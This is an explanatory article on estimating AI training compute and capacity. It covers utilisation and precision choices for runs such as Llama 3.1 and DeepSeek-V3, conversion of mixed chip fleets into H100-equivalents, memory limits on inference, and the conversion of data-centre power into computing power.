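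Assuming a typical utilisation is risky, as the smaller Llama models show. The model card lists 7.0 million hours for the 70-billion-parameter version and 1.46 million for the 8-billion-parameter version. Each was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so the 6ND rule implies utilisations of 25% and 14%, respectively. Counting attention operations raises the lower figure, but not above 20%. Assuming 40% for the 8-billion-parameter model would therefore overestimate its training compute by more than a factor of two, even with the right chip and the exact number of hours.

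Notebookcheck, a technology news site, reported 39.3 million GPU-hours for the 405B model, but that figure is the total for all three sizes. Using it would lower the implied utilisation to 27%, which is still plausible, so a reader couldn't detect the mistake from the percentage alone. However, the article also says that pre-training took "over 54 days" on up to 16,384 chips, which can provide only 21 million GPU-hours in 54 days. Meta's paper gives 54 days as the period in which Meta tracked interruptions, not the length of the whole run. At full cluster size, the correct 30.84 million GPU-hours would take 78 days.

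### DeepSeek-V3 and the choice of precision

DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. It has slower links between chips but the same peak speeds for this kind of arithmetic. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* divides the GPU-hours by stage:

| Stage | H800-hours |
|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 |
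| Post-training | 5,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 |

The earlier count of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP covers pre-training only, so it should be compared with the 2.664 million hours in the first row. DeepSeek used a mixture of 8-bit and longer numbers, which leaves two candidates for the peak:

| Peak | FLOP at peak speed | Implied utilisation | Estimate if an outsider assumes 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, 989 trillion FLOP/s | 9.5 × 10^24 | 35% | 3.8 × 10^24 |
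| 8-bit, 1,979 trillion FLOP/s | 1.9 × 10^25 | 17% | 7.6 × 10^24 |

Both percentages are correct. Each chip performed about 343 trillion model operations per second, and the percentages compare this speed with different maximums.

The choice of peak matters most to outsiders, who have to guess the utilisation. Typical values, such as 40%, come mostly from 16-bit runs. Using 40% with the 8-bit peak gives an estimate 2.3 times the count from the model's design, while using it with the 16-bit peak gives an estimate only about 15% too high.

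The real maximum speed for mixed precision lies between the two peaks. If 90% of the operations used 8-bit numbers and the rest used 16-bit numbers, the maximum would be 1 ÷ (0.9/1,979 + 0.1/989), or about 1,800 trillion FLOP/s. DeepSeek's utilisation would then be 19%. Calculating this properly requires the share of operations at each precision, which outsiders seldom know.

When work at several precisions shares the same chips, Erben, Negele and colleagues recommend using the chips' peak rate at the lowest of those precisions. They accept that this may overestimate compute because they are writing for regulators, who would rather overestimate than miss a large run. The method is a poor default for estimating the most likely value unless the assumed utilisation is also lower.

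Assuming a speed per chip avoids most of this problem. Llama 3.1 405B averaged about 341 trillion model operations per second per GPU over its reported GPU-hours, almost the same as DeepSeek-V3, although Meta trained in 16-bit and DeepSeek mostly in 8-bit. Epoch AI's projections treat 50% of the H100's 16-bit peak and 25% of its 8-bit peak as equivalent starting points, since both are about 495 trillion FLOP/s. That speed looks optimistic compared with these two runs, but the approach is sound.

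DeepSeek's hours may also leave out some lost time. DeepSeek reports 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, and multiplying that by 14.8 trillion tokens gives exactly the reported total of 2,664,000. DeepSeek may have calculated the total from a typical rate instead of adding up its logs. If so, the total would omit interruptions, and the true utilisation over the whole run would be slightly lower than 35%.

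*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general formulas to predict 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and about 2.5 million GPU-hours, reasonably close to the 2.8 million GPU-hours that DeepSeek reported. Its predicted cost of $2.9 million was about half of DeepSeek's $5.6 million, mainly because DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, while the prediction implies about $1.16. Two estimates of a model's cost can therefore differ widely even when the estimates of its compute are close.

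### Models whose developers publish nothing

For many leading models, outsiders have to estimate the hours as well. They combine reports about the developer's cluster with a plausible running time and a typical utilisation.

According to Erben, Negele and colleagues, OpenAI reportedly used about 25,000 A100s to train GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that recent leading runs lasted roughly 100 days, with GPT-4 as one of its data points. At the A100's 16-bit peak of 312 trillion FLOP/s, the cluster could have performed 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP in that time, or 2.0 to 3.4 × 10^25 at 30–50% utilisation. This range is misleadingly narrow because it includes only the uncertainty in utilisation. The number of chips and the running time come from secondhand reports, and either could be wrong.

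Epoch AI assigns each estimate in its database to one of three confidence levels, each meant as a 90% interval:

| Level | Range around the estimate | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | Factor of 3 either way | Reported compute, or reported hardware and hours with only utilisation missing |
| Likely | Factor of 10 | Further gaps, such as unknown precision |
| Speculative | Factor of 31 | Running time and hardware inferred from credible ranges |

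Epoch AI gives the estimate of GPT-4's training compute as an example of a speculative one. The central value is 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, and a factor of 31 either way gives a range from 9 × 10^23 to 8 × 10^26 FLOP.

Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated at more than 10^26 FLOP. A rough calculation shows why that is plausible. xAI's cluster in Memphis reached 100,000 H100s in July 2024, and Epoch AI's figure of about 100 days for leading runs also draws on Grok 3. If xAI used the whole cluster for that long at 40% of the 16-bit peak, the result is:

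100,000 × (8.64 × 10^6) × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 = 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP

If the estimate is off by up to a factor of three either way, the model used between 1.1 × 10^26 and 1.0 × 10^27 operations, which is still above 10^26. If the error could be as large as a factor of ten, the lower end falls to 3.4 × 10^25, so the total could be below 10^26.

The hardware limits the upper end of such a range. Even at their full 16-bit peak, 100,000 H100s could perform only 8.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. A factor of ten would put the upper end at 3.4 × 10^27 FLOP, which would require many more chips, a much longer run or both. The hardware sets no similar limit on the lower end, because xAI could have used part of the cluster for other work, and people outside the company might not know.

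For models with extensive reinforcement learning, the hardware method has the advantage of including the operations for writing and scoring answers, which outsiders can't easily count. But it can't separate the final model's operations from those of failed experiments and other jobs that ran on the same chips, so it counts them too. It also misses work on hardware outside the developer's control, such as another company's model accessed over the internet.

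When even the hardware is unknown, Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose training compute is known. It then finds the compute at which the curve matches the model's score. Averaging these estimates across many benchmarks makes the result more stable, and Epoch AI checks the fit by leaving out some of the scores.

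Better data or algorithms also raise scores, so this method overestimates the compute used by an unusually efficient model. Epoch AI reduces this error by comparing models of similar efficiency. For the leading language models of 2024, it used models roughly as efficient as the Llama 3 family or more so. It also warns against using these estimates to study how compute affects benchmark scores, because the estimates are already based on an assumed relationship between the two.

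### Signs of a bad estimate

Hardware-based and design-based estimates of the same run can differ noticeably. Erben, Negele and colleagues compared the two methods for 23 models and found that the estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They also cite earlier work in which the difference was at most a factor of two.

They suggest combining the estimates with a harmonic mean, which gives more weight to the lower one. This reduces the error from a large overestimate but doesn't remove it. For DeepSeek-V3, the harmonic mean of 3.3 × 10^24 and the mistaken 7.6 × 10^24 is 4.6 × 10^24, still about 40% too high. It is usually better to find out why the estimates disagree than to average them, and the size of the disagreement often points to the cause.

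| Symptom | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Implied utilisation above 60% | Missing GPU-hours, a 16-bit peak for an 8-bit run, or total parameters instead of active ones |
| Implied utilisation below 20% | An 8-bit or sparse peak, hours that cover several models, or a genuinely inefficient run |
| Estimates differ by a factor of exactly two | 16-bit and 8-bit peaks, ordinary and sparse peaks, or a multiply-add that one author counts as one operation |
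| Estimates differ by a factor of exactly four | A sparse 8-bit peak in place of an ordinary 16-bit peak |
| One estimate is a third higher | Recomputed operations |
| Estimates differ by a factor of 24, 60 or 3,600 | Time in the wrong unit |
| Estimates differ by a factor of 1,000 | Confusion between thousands, millions and billions |
| GPU-hours divided by chips disagree with the stated running time | Figures from different models or different stages of training |
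| Both methods agree to several digits | Someone calculated one figure from the other |

The 60% limit is a warning level, and real systems can exceed it. Epoch AI measured up to 75% on single chips running image networks, and Google's software reportedly reached 62% on a large system. A result above 100% is always wrong. For example, counting all of DeepSeek-V3's parameters instead of only the active ones gives 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, which would imply 630% of the 16-bit peak.

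Even careful readers can miss errors in units. *DeepResearchEval* (2026), a paper on testing AI research assistants, includes the claim that DeepSeek-V3 took "2,788M" GPU-hours. A human annotator marked the claim as right, but an AI checker flagged it because DeepSeek had reported 2.788 million, a thousandth as many. Dividing by the number of chips would have exposed the mistake, because 2,788 million GPU-hours would take about 155 years on DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 H800s.

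## Adding up different kinds of chips

Large developers often use several kinds of chips. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025), in *TPUv7*, reported that Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus and Google's Gemini 3 relied mostly on Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. People usually describe a mixed fleet in H100-equivalents (H100e). Converting each chip type takes one division, but the total can double depending on the numerical precision used. Two fleets with the same total can also generate text at very different speeds.

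### Why a chip count misleads

The table lists chips from five makers. Speeds are ordinary (not sparse) peaks from the makers' specifications, in trillion FLOP/s.

| Chip | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | Memory, GB | Memory bandwidth, TB/s | Chip power, W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 1,979 | None | 80 | 3.35 | 700 |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 1,979 | None | 141 | 4.8 | 700 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 186 | 8.0 | 1,200 |
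| Nvidia GB300 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 288 | 8.0 | 1,400 |
| Google TPU v7 | 2,307 | 4,614 | None | 192 | 7.4 | Not given |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 667 | 1,299 | None | 96 | 2.9 | Not given |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 671 | 2,517 | 2,517 | 144 | 4.9 | Not given |
| AMD MI355X | 2,517 | 5,033 | 10,066 | 288 | 8.0 | 1,400 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 752 | 1,504 | None | 128 | 3.2 | Not given |

"None" means the chip has no 4-bit arithmetic. The Ascend's 8-bit figure is for whole numbers, because the chip has no 8-bit floating-point mode.

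Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana, which Anthropic uses, had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). About 186,000 GB200s would have the same peak 8-bit performance. The word "chip" is also ambiguous. A GB200 contains two large pieces of silicon, and Nvidia has sometimes counted each piece as a GPU, which doubles the count for the same hardware.

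Counts that include every kind of chip are even worse. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* responds to a claim by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that China makes 60% of the world's "mainstream chips". That category probably includes the controllers in washing machines and car engines, which can't train a language model. ChinaTalk recommends comparing FLOP/s instead, but then lists Nvidia's B200 at "roughly 10 petaFLOPs of dense FP8 performance". That is about twice the chip's actual dense 8-bit rating and matches its sparse 8-bit or dense 4-bit rating. Anyone who used this figure would count each B200 as five H100s.

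Leaving out the precision can cause an error of similar size. Introl's *AI Accelerators Beyond GPUs* lists Trainium3 at 2.52 petaflop/s, which is its 8-bit peak, but doesn't state the precision. A reader who took this for the 16-bit peak would think Trainium3 was as fast as a GB300, when at 16 bits it is about a quarter as fast.

### Converting a mixed fleet

As in the earlier Aiken figures, Epoch AI compares peak speeds at 8 bits:

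H100-equivalents = number of chips × 8-bit peak ÷ 1,979 trillion FLOP/s

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains these choices. The H100 was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, and the leading developers now use 8-bit numbers widely for both training and inference. Epoch AI adds that the choice of precision seldom matters, because a chip's peak speed usually doubles when the numbers are half as long.

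A hypothetical fleet has 100,000 chips: 20,000 H200s, 40,000 GB300s, 20,000 TPU v7s and 20,000 Trainium3s. A GB300's 8-bit peak is 5,000 TFLOP/s and an H100's is 1,979, so each GB300 has a weight of 2.53 and the 40,000 GB300s come to about 101,100 H100e. The other weights are 1.00 for the H200, 2.33 for the TPU v7 and 1.27 for the Trainium3. The 16-bit column uses the H100's 16-bit peak, 989 TFLOP/s, as the divisor.

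| Chip | Number | H100e at 16 bits | H100e at 8 bits | H100e at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| GB300 | 40,000 | 101,100 | 101,100 | 303,200 |
| TPU v7 | 20,000 | 46,700 | 46,600 | 46,600 |
| Trainium3 | 20,000 | 13,600 | 25,400 | 25,400 |
| Total | 100,000 | 181,400 | 193,100 | 395,200 |

Moving from 8 to 16 bits changes the total by only 6%, although the weight given to the Trainium3s falls by nearly half. At 4 bits the total doubles, almost entirely because of the GB300s.

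The 4-bit column also requires choosing a divisor, because an H100 can store numbers in 4 bits to save memory but has to do the arithmetic at 8 bits or more. The table uses the H100's 8-bit speed, 1,979, as the divisor and counts chips without a 4-bit mode at their 8-bit speed. Doubling the divisor, as if the H100 ran twice as fast at 4 bits, would halve the total to 197,600. A 4-bit total in H100e therefore means little unless its author explains the divisor.

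IFP, an American think tank, estimated that unrestricted exports of H200s would reduce the American lead over China in computing power to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. The range depends partly on how widely developers adopt 4-bit arithmetic, which the H200 lacks.

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) also uses the name H100e, but for a different unit based on Total Processing Performance (TPP), the US export-control score that multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800. By this measure, a GB300 counts as 2.5 H100s at its 8-bit speed and 3.8 at its 4-bit speed. Epoch AI also uses TPP to calculate chips' performance per dollar, so even figures from one organisation can be based on different weights.

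### Arithmetic limits and memory limits

IFP describes the H200 as "essentially a memory-heavy version of the H100". The two chips have the same peak speed and each counts as one H100e, but the H200 generates text faster.

The reason is that a chip has to fetch numbers from memory before it can multiply them. Engineers use the roofline model to work out whether arithmetic or memory traffic limits a program:

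highest possible speed = the smaller of (peak FLOP/s) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

"Operations per byte" is the number of operations the chip performs for each byte it fetches. On a graph, the limit on operations per second rises with this number and then flattens at the chip's peak, like a roof. An H100 fetches at most 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so it needs about 590 operations per byte to reach its 8-bit peak. An H200 needs about 410.

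Suppose a dense model has 70 billion parameters of one byte each. To write one token for one user, the chip has to fetch all 70 gigabytes, and it performs only two operations per byte. The limits are:

| | H100 | H200 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second that memory allows | 48 | 69 |
| Tokens per second that arithmetic allows | 14,100 | 14,100 |

The H200 is therefore 43% faster in this case, and the arithmetic units of both chips are idle more than 99% of the time.

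Operators reduce this waste by serving many users together, because the chip can then fetch the parameters once and use them for everyone's next token. With 295 users, the H100 would reach 590 operations per byte. But the chip must also keep the stored results for each user's earlier tokens in memory. In a model with the layout of Llama 3.1 70B, these results take about 1.6 gigabytes for a 10,000-token conversation at 8 bits. After loading the parameters, an H100 has room for about six such conversations and an H200 for about 43. That limits the H100 to 250 tokens per second in total, and the H200 to nearly 1,500. The gap is much smaller when the operator spreads the model over several chips, since the parameters then take up less of each chip's memory.

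None of this applies to reading a long prompt. The chip processes thousands of prompt tokens at once, so it performs many operations per byte, and an H100 and an H200 have the same limit. AI Central's *Tools For The Job* describes how hardware companies now build separate equipment for reading prompts and generating text. AMD, for example, uses its own chips for the first and chips from Cerebras for the second. Cerebras puts memory directly on the processor. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* points out that the usual bandwidth figure, which measures traffic from separate memory chips, doesn't suit such designs.

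Epoch AI has started to publish a second measure for inference. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) describes this index, which combines FLOP/s with memory and communication between chips. According to the Russian technology site iXBT, in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), the index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when each has 262,000 tokens of stored context and about 1,000 new ones. One GB300 is worth eight H200s on this index, compared with 2.5 by peak 8-bit performance. The GB300 has only 1.7 times the H200's memory bandwidth and twice its memory, so much of its advantage must come from 4-bit numbers and better links between chips.

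The choice of measure also changes estimates of global growth. Li calculates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's 8-bit peak grew 2.6 times between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while its capacity for this kind of inference grew 4.6 times. The iXBT report gives a 90% interval of 4.2 to 5.1 for the larger figure. That interval covers uncertainty about which chips were sold, but not about the index, which ignores differences in software. When Epoch AI checked the index against a real model, Kimi K3, a GB300 achieved about half the predicted throughput. The index is still a better guide than peak speed for long conversations, but the factor of eight shouldn't be applied to training or short prompts.

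### Links between chips

Large models need many chips, which have to exchange results constantly. According to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, an H100 can send 450 gigabytes per second to the other seven GPUs in its group but only 50 to GPUs elsewhere. In Nvidia's newer GB200 systems, these groups have 72 GPUs instead of eight. H100-equivalents don't account for these links, so a thousand H100s in separate buildings count the same as a thousand in one well-connected cluster.

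Totals in H100e also don't reflect the difficulty of combining different chips in one training run. *Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs* (2026) describes obstacles including differences in memory and connection speed. Its first method for getting the two makers' GPUs to communicate was to pass data through the servers' CPUs. A fleet of 193,100 H100e with four kinds of chips is therefore more like four separate clusters than one large one.

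Software can matter as much as hardware. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* gives the example of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, whose attention calculations use blocks of 64 numbers. That size is common in models for GPUs but fits Google's TPUs badly. Google has a commercial interest in explaining away poor results on its chips, but the mismatch is real, and the same TPU could perform much better with a model designed for it.

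### Sold, owned, installed and used

An H100e total can refer to chips sold by makers, owned by a company, running in data centres, or used by a developer. Epoch AI tracks sales, ownership and use in separate databases, and its data centre research covers installed chips.

The sales database counts chips that are ready for installation, whether or not they are running. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia's chips start running between half a quarter and two quarters after Nvidia records the sale. This delay matters because the stock grows so fast. If the stock grows by a factor of 2.6 a year, a one-quarter delay makes the installed total about 21% smaller than the total sold. Epoch AI also doesn't subtract retired chips, but it expects the effect to be small because most of the stock is recent.

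In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock at more than 15 million H100e. That was probably too low even then, because Epoch AI had Nvidia's revenue data only up to October 2025. By that month, Nvidia had disclosed shipments of 4 million Hopper chips (the H100's generation) and 3 million Blackwell chips (the next generation). At 2.53 H100e per Blackwell chip, this comes to 11.6 million H100e for Nvidia alone. Epoch AI now estimates that Nvidia's total was over 13 million by the end of that year.

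If the stock was 15 million in October 2025 and grew at the recent rate of 2.6 times a year, it reached about 30 million by the middle of 2026. This is a rough extrapolation. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports a higher average growth rate of 3.3 times a year since 2022. Some suppliers are growing much faster. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, doubled its TPU shipments in one quarter to 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

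Most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals for chip sales extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction from the central estimate. Epoch AI is most confident in its figures for Nvidia and least confident in those for Amazon's Trainium.

For use, the latest estimates are for December 2025 and come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026):

| Developer | Central estimate, H100e | 90% interval |
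|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The central estimates add up to 6.1 million H100e, or about 40% of even January's low estimate of the world total. OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. They would therefore be near the bottom of a table of owners, and adding owners' totals to users' totals would count many chips twice.

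The central estimates make the ranking look more certain than it is. The intervals for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap almost completely. Epoch AI says that Anthropic was "almost certainly well behind OpenAI", but the two companies' intervals also overlap, from 1.25 to 1.72 million. The claim might still be justified, because both estimates share assumptions about Nvidia's chips, and an error in those assumptions would move both estimates in the same direction. The main evidence for Anthropic's total is also weak, because it comes from a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for investors.

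Part of the uncertainty is about which chips to count as a developer's. Cloud companies run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, and whether those chips are counted could change a developer's total by 10–25%. At Google and Meta, the line between the AI laboratory and the rest of the company is also unclear.

Epoch AI bases the OpenAI estimate on the company's disclosed electrical power and checks it against spending:

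H100-equivalents = yearly spending rate ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760 hours)

The estimate for Anthropic at the end of 2024 is based mainly on spending. Epoch AI estimated that the company was spending $3.58 billion a year at $1.95 per hour, which gives about 209,000 H100e. For OpenAI at the end of 2025, the spending method gives 1.64 million, close to the 1.74 million from power. For the end of 2024, the two methods give 506,000 and 384,000, a difference of about a third. The power figure is probably better, because annual spending doesn't measure how many chips the company was renting in December.

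### Weighting GPU-hours

Developers have better information about their own chips than outsiders do. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies regularly publish how they divide their computing power among activities. Each company would log the chip type and GPU-hours of every job, convert the hours into one unit, such as H100-equivalent hours, and publish the conversion ratios. In a blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) call the converted hours "quality-adjusted GPU-hours".

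One job in Dean and Larsen's sample log used 96,000 GPU-hours on GB200s. Epoch AI counts each GB200 as 2.53 H100 equivalents, so the job used about 243,000 H100e-hours. Outsiders could check the total of such a log against the company's capacity. By Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 provided about 586 million H100e-hours every two weeks. A log with far fewer hours would suggest missing jobs. Dean and Larsen want companies to report spare chips, downtime and unused new equipment as a separate category, so idle time wouldn't explain the gap.

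The ratios can change the published shares a great deal. Suppose a company spends 1 million GB300-hours on research and 2 million Trainium3-hours on serving customers:

| Weighting | Research share of the total |
|---|---|
| Unweighted GPU-hours | 33% |
| 16-bit peak | 65% |
| 8-bit peak | 50% |
| 4-bit peak | 75% |

An outsider such as Epoch AI has little choice but to use one ratio per chip, because it doesn't know what each chip was doing. A company could set a different ratio for each kind of work. Dean's 2025 forecast did something similar, using TPP for general totals and memory bandwidth for text generation. Separate ratios would describe the work more accurately, but a company could choose the ones that gave the most convenient result. For a public disclosure, a fixed 8-bit ratio is probably the better default, provided that the company also publishes its unweighted hours for each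 chip type so that readers can apply other ratios.

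## Converting electricity into computing power

Companies often announce data centres in megawatts or gigawatts without mentioning the chips. An outsider can still estimate the computing capacity, because a given type of chip needs a fairly predictable amount of electricity. But "one gigawatt" can mean several things, and one meaning can imply more than twice as many chips as another. The estimate also depends on the chip generation, since a gigawatt of Nvidia's GB200s has about 1.8 times the peak speed of a gigawatt of H100s.

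### What a megawatt figure can refer to

The table uses a site full of GB200s as an example. The ratios come from Epoch AI, which calculated them from Nvidia's specifications and industry averages.

| Quantity | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | The most power the utility will deliver to the site | Varies |
| Facility power | Everything on the site at full load, including cooling and electrical losses | 1,000 MW |
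| IT power | Servers, network switches and other computing equipment at full load | 714 MW |
| Chips' rated power | The AI chips alone, at the maximum their maker specifies | 410 MW |
| Average draw | What the whole site uses over time | 600–800 MW |

The grid connection is the least reliable guide to computing capacity. An owner who plans to expand may secure more grid power than the current buildings need, while a site with its own generators may need a smaller connection. Abilene, for example, has gas turbines as well as substations. Permits for backup generators can also indicate a site's size, but Epoch AI's *Methodology* warns that backup capacity is sometimes far below the site's peak demand.

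Power usage effectiveness (PUE) relates facility power to IT power:

PUE = facility power ÷ IT power

At a PUE of 1.4, a site needs 1.4 watts for every watt that its computing equipment uses. PUE can't be below 1, so a value such as 0.7 means someone divided the wrong way round. Pilz and colleagues invert the ratio when they define PUE in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), although they correctly give 1.0 as the ideal value.

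PUE is usually given as an annual average, which is the right figure for calculating energy use. Google's data centres averaged 1.09 in 2025. Converting a site's capacity requires the peak PUE, which is usually a little higher because cooling equipment works hardest on hot days. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for other operators. The 96 sites in its database have 15.1 gigawatts of IT power and 19.6 gigawatts of facility power, an overall ratio of 1.3.

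Announcements often don't specify whether a power figure is IT power or facility power. OpenAI said it had about 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI thinks there is a 90% chance that this was IT power, and its estimate of 1.74 million H100e depends mostly on that reading. If OpenAI meant facility power, the total would be just over 1 million H100e.

Even figures from one organisation may not be comparable. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* says the database tracks facility power, but the current version of the database ranks sites by IT power. Someone who compared an old figure with a new one could mistake the change of definition for slower growth.

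The estimates are also uncertain. Epoch AI had six sources for facility power at Abilene, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and settled on 147. In general, it expects its figures for IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

### One gigawatt in H100-equivalents

Converting facility power into computing power starts with the power one chip uses, plus its share of the power used by the equipment around it. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, but Nvidia rates a server with eight of them at 10,200 watts, or 1,275 per chip. The difference goes to ordinary processors, memory, fans and network parts. Switches and other equipment outside the servers add about 14%, and cooling and electrical losses add 40% to that total at a PUE of 1.4.

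| Step | H100 | GB200 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip's rated power | 700 W | 1,200 W |
| Server power per chip | 1,275 W | 1,833 W |
| IT power per chip (× 1.14) | 1,453 W | 2,090 W |
| Facility power per chip (× 1.4) | 2,035 W | 2,926 W |
| Chips per gigawatt | 491,000 | 342,000 |
| H100e per chip, at 8 bits | 1 | 2.53 |
| H100e per gigawatt | 491,000 | 865,000 |
| Facility watts per H100e | 2,035 | 1,157 |

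Dividing a gigawatt by an H100's 700-watt power rating overestimates how many of the chips a one-gigawatt site can run. The result, 1.43 million, is nearly three times too high because the calculation leaves no electricity for the rest of the site.

The type of operator matters less. At a PUE of 1.2, a gigawatt would support 573,000 H100s, or enough GB200s for about 1.01 million H100e. If the announced gigawatt were IT power, the totals would be 688,000 and 1.21 million.

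A newer chip doesn't always increase the number of H100e a gigawatt can support. The GB300 has the same 8-bit peak as the GB200 but needs more server power, at 1,944 watts, so a gigawatt supports only about 815,000 H100e. The GB300's advantages are in 4-bit arithmetic and memory, which H100e doesn't measure.

The same method explains the constant 2.2 kilowatts per chip at Meta's Aiken site. Multiplying 1,944 watts by 1.14 gives 2.2 kilowatts, so Aiken's 129 megawatts must be IT power. The method also works for Abilene, where 824 megawatts of IT power would support 997,000 H100e with GB200s, close to the 1.019 million that Epoch AI lists. Neither match is independent evidence, because Epoch AI uses these same ratios to fill gaps in its data.

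A site can have more electrical power than another but less computing power. Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana has the most IT power in Epoch AI's database, at 1,037 megawatts, and the computing power of 818,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 has 1.112 million H100e on 946 megawatts. New Carlisle uses Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which need about 1,330 watts of IT power per H100e, compared with about 830 for a GB200.

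### The 10-gigawatt world total

In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that makers had sold more than 15 million H100e of AI chips worldwide, which would draw more than 10 gigawatts, or about 0.7 kilowatts per H100e. That is only a third to three-fifths of the facility power in the conversion above, and almost exactly the rated power of one H100.

The main reason is that the 10 gigawatts covers only the chips, not servers and data centres. Epoch AI calculated it by multiplying each chip's rated power by the number sold. In a later estimate, it multiplied the chips' power by 2.5 to include everything else and got about 30 gigawatts for all chips sold by the end of 2025.

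The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* says that the hardware "collectively requires over 10 gigawatts of power" but doesn't mention the overhead. A reader who took this figure for facility power would underestimate the electricity needed by more than half.

The close match with the H100's 700 watts is partly a coincidence, because H100s and H200s made up only about a quarter of the total. The chips vary widely in rated power per H100e, as figures from Epoch AI's sales data show:

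| Chip | Rated watts | H100e per chip | Rated watts per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 400 | 0.15 | 2,670 |
| Nvidia A100 | 400 | 0.32 | 1,270 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 500 | 0.67 | 740 |
| Nvidia H100 | 700 | 1.00 | 700 |
| Nvidia B300 | 1,400 | 2.53 | 550 |
| Nvidia B200 | 1,200 | 2.53 | 470 |
| Google TPU v7 | 960 | 2.33 | 410 |

The H20 performs poorly per watt because Nvidia reduced its speed to comply with American export rules for China. Adding up every row of the sales data gives about 18.1 million H100e and 11.8 gigawatts, or 0.65 kilowatts per H100e. The power figures are slightly too low because the data lists zero watts for a million of Amazon's older chips.

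The world average is therefore a poor guide to any particular site. With the 2.5 multiplier, it is about 1.6 kilowatts of facility power per H100e, which is too high for a new GB200 site and too low for an H100 site.

### Rated power and actual power

A chip's rated power, or thermal design power (TDP), is roughly the most it can draw continuously. Operators need it to size cables and cooling, but it is less suitable for calculating energy use. In *How useful is GPU manufacturer TDP for estimating AI workload energy?*, Mytton says people often mistake TDP for the actual draw.

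*Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (2024) reports measurements on a server with eight H100s. While the server trained a Llama model, its GPUs were busy 93% of the time and it drew a median of 7.9 kilowatts, 77% of its rated maximum of 10.2 kilowatts. A test that ran the processors as hard as possible reached 8.4 kilowatts. A later paper, *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty in AI Training Energy Estimation* (2025), puts power draw under demanding workloads at 76% of the rated maximum.

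Other jobs draw far less. *Energy Consumption in Parallel Neural Network Training* (2025) gives measurements for FourCastNet, a weather-forecasting model:

| GPUs | Running time | Energy | Average per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 H100s | 105 hours | 116 kWh | 274 W |
| 16 H100s | 32 hours | 145 kWh | 282 W |
| 4 A100s | 140 hours | 121 kWh | 216 W |
| 16 A100s | 43 hours | 145 kWh | 209 W |

Multiplying the H100s' GPU-hours by 700 watts would overstate the energy used by a factor of about 2.5. Using 16 H100s instead of 4, with the same batch size, cut the running time by more than two-thirds but raised the energy used by 26%.

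The H100s also used almost as much energy as the A100s in this job, because they finished sooner but drew more power. According to the specifications, an H100 should need only about 55% as much energy per 16-bit operation as an A100.

### Energy per operation

Dividing a chip's power by its speed gives the energy per operation. For an H100 at its 16-bit peak:

700 watts ÷ (9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s) = 7.1 × 10^-13 joules

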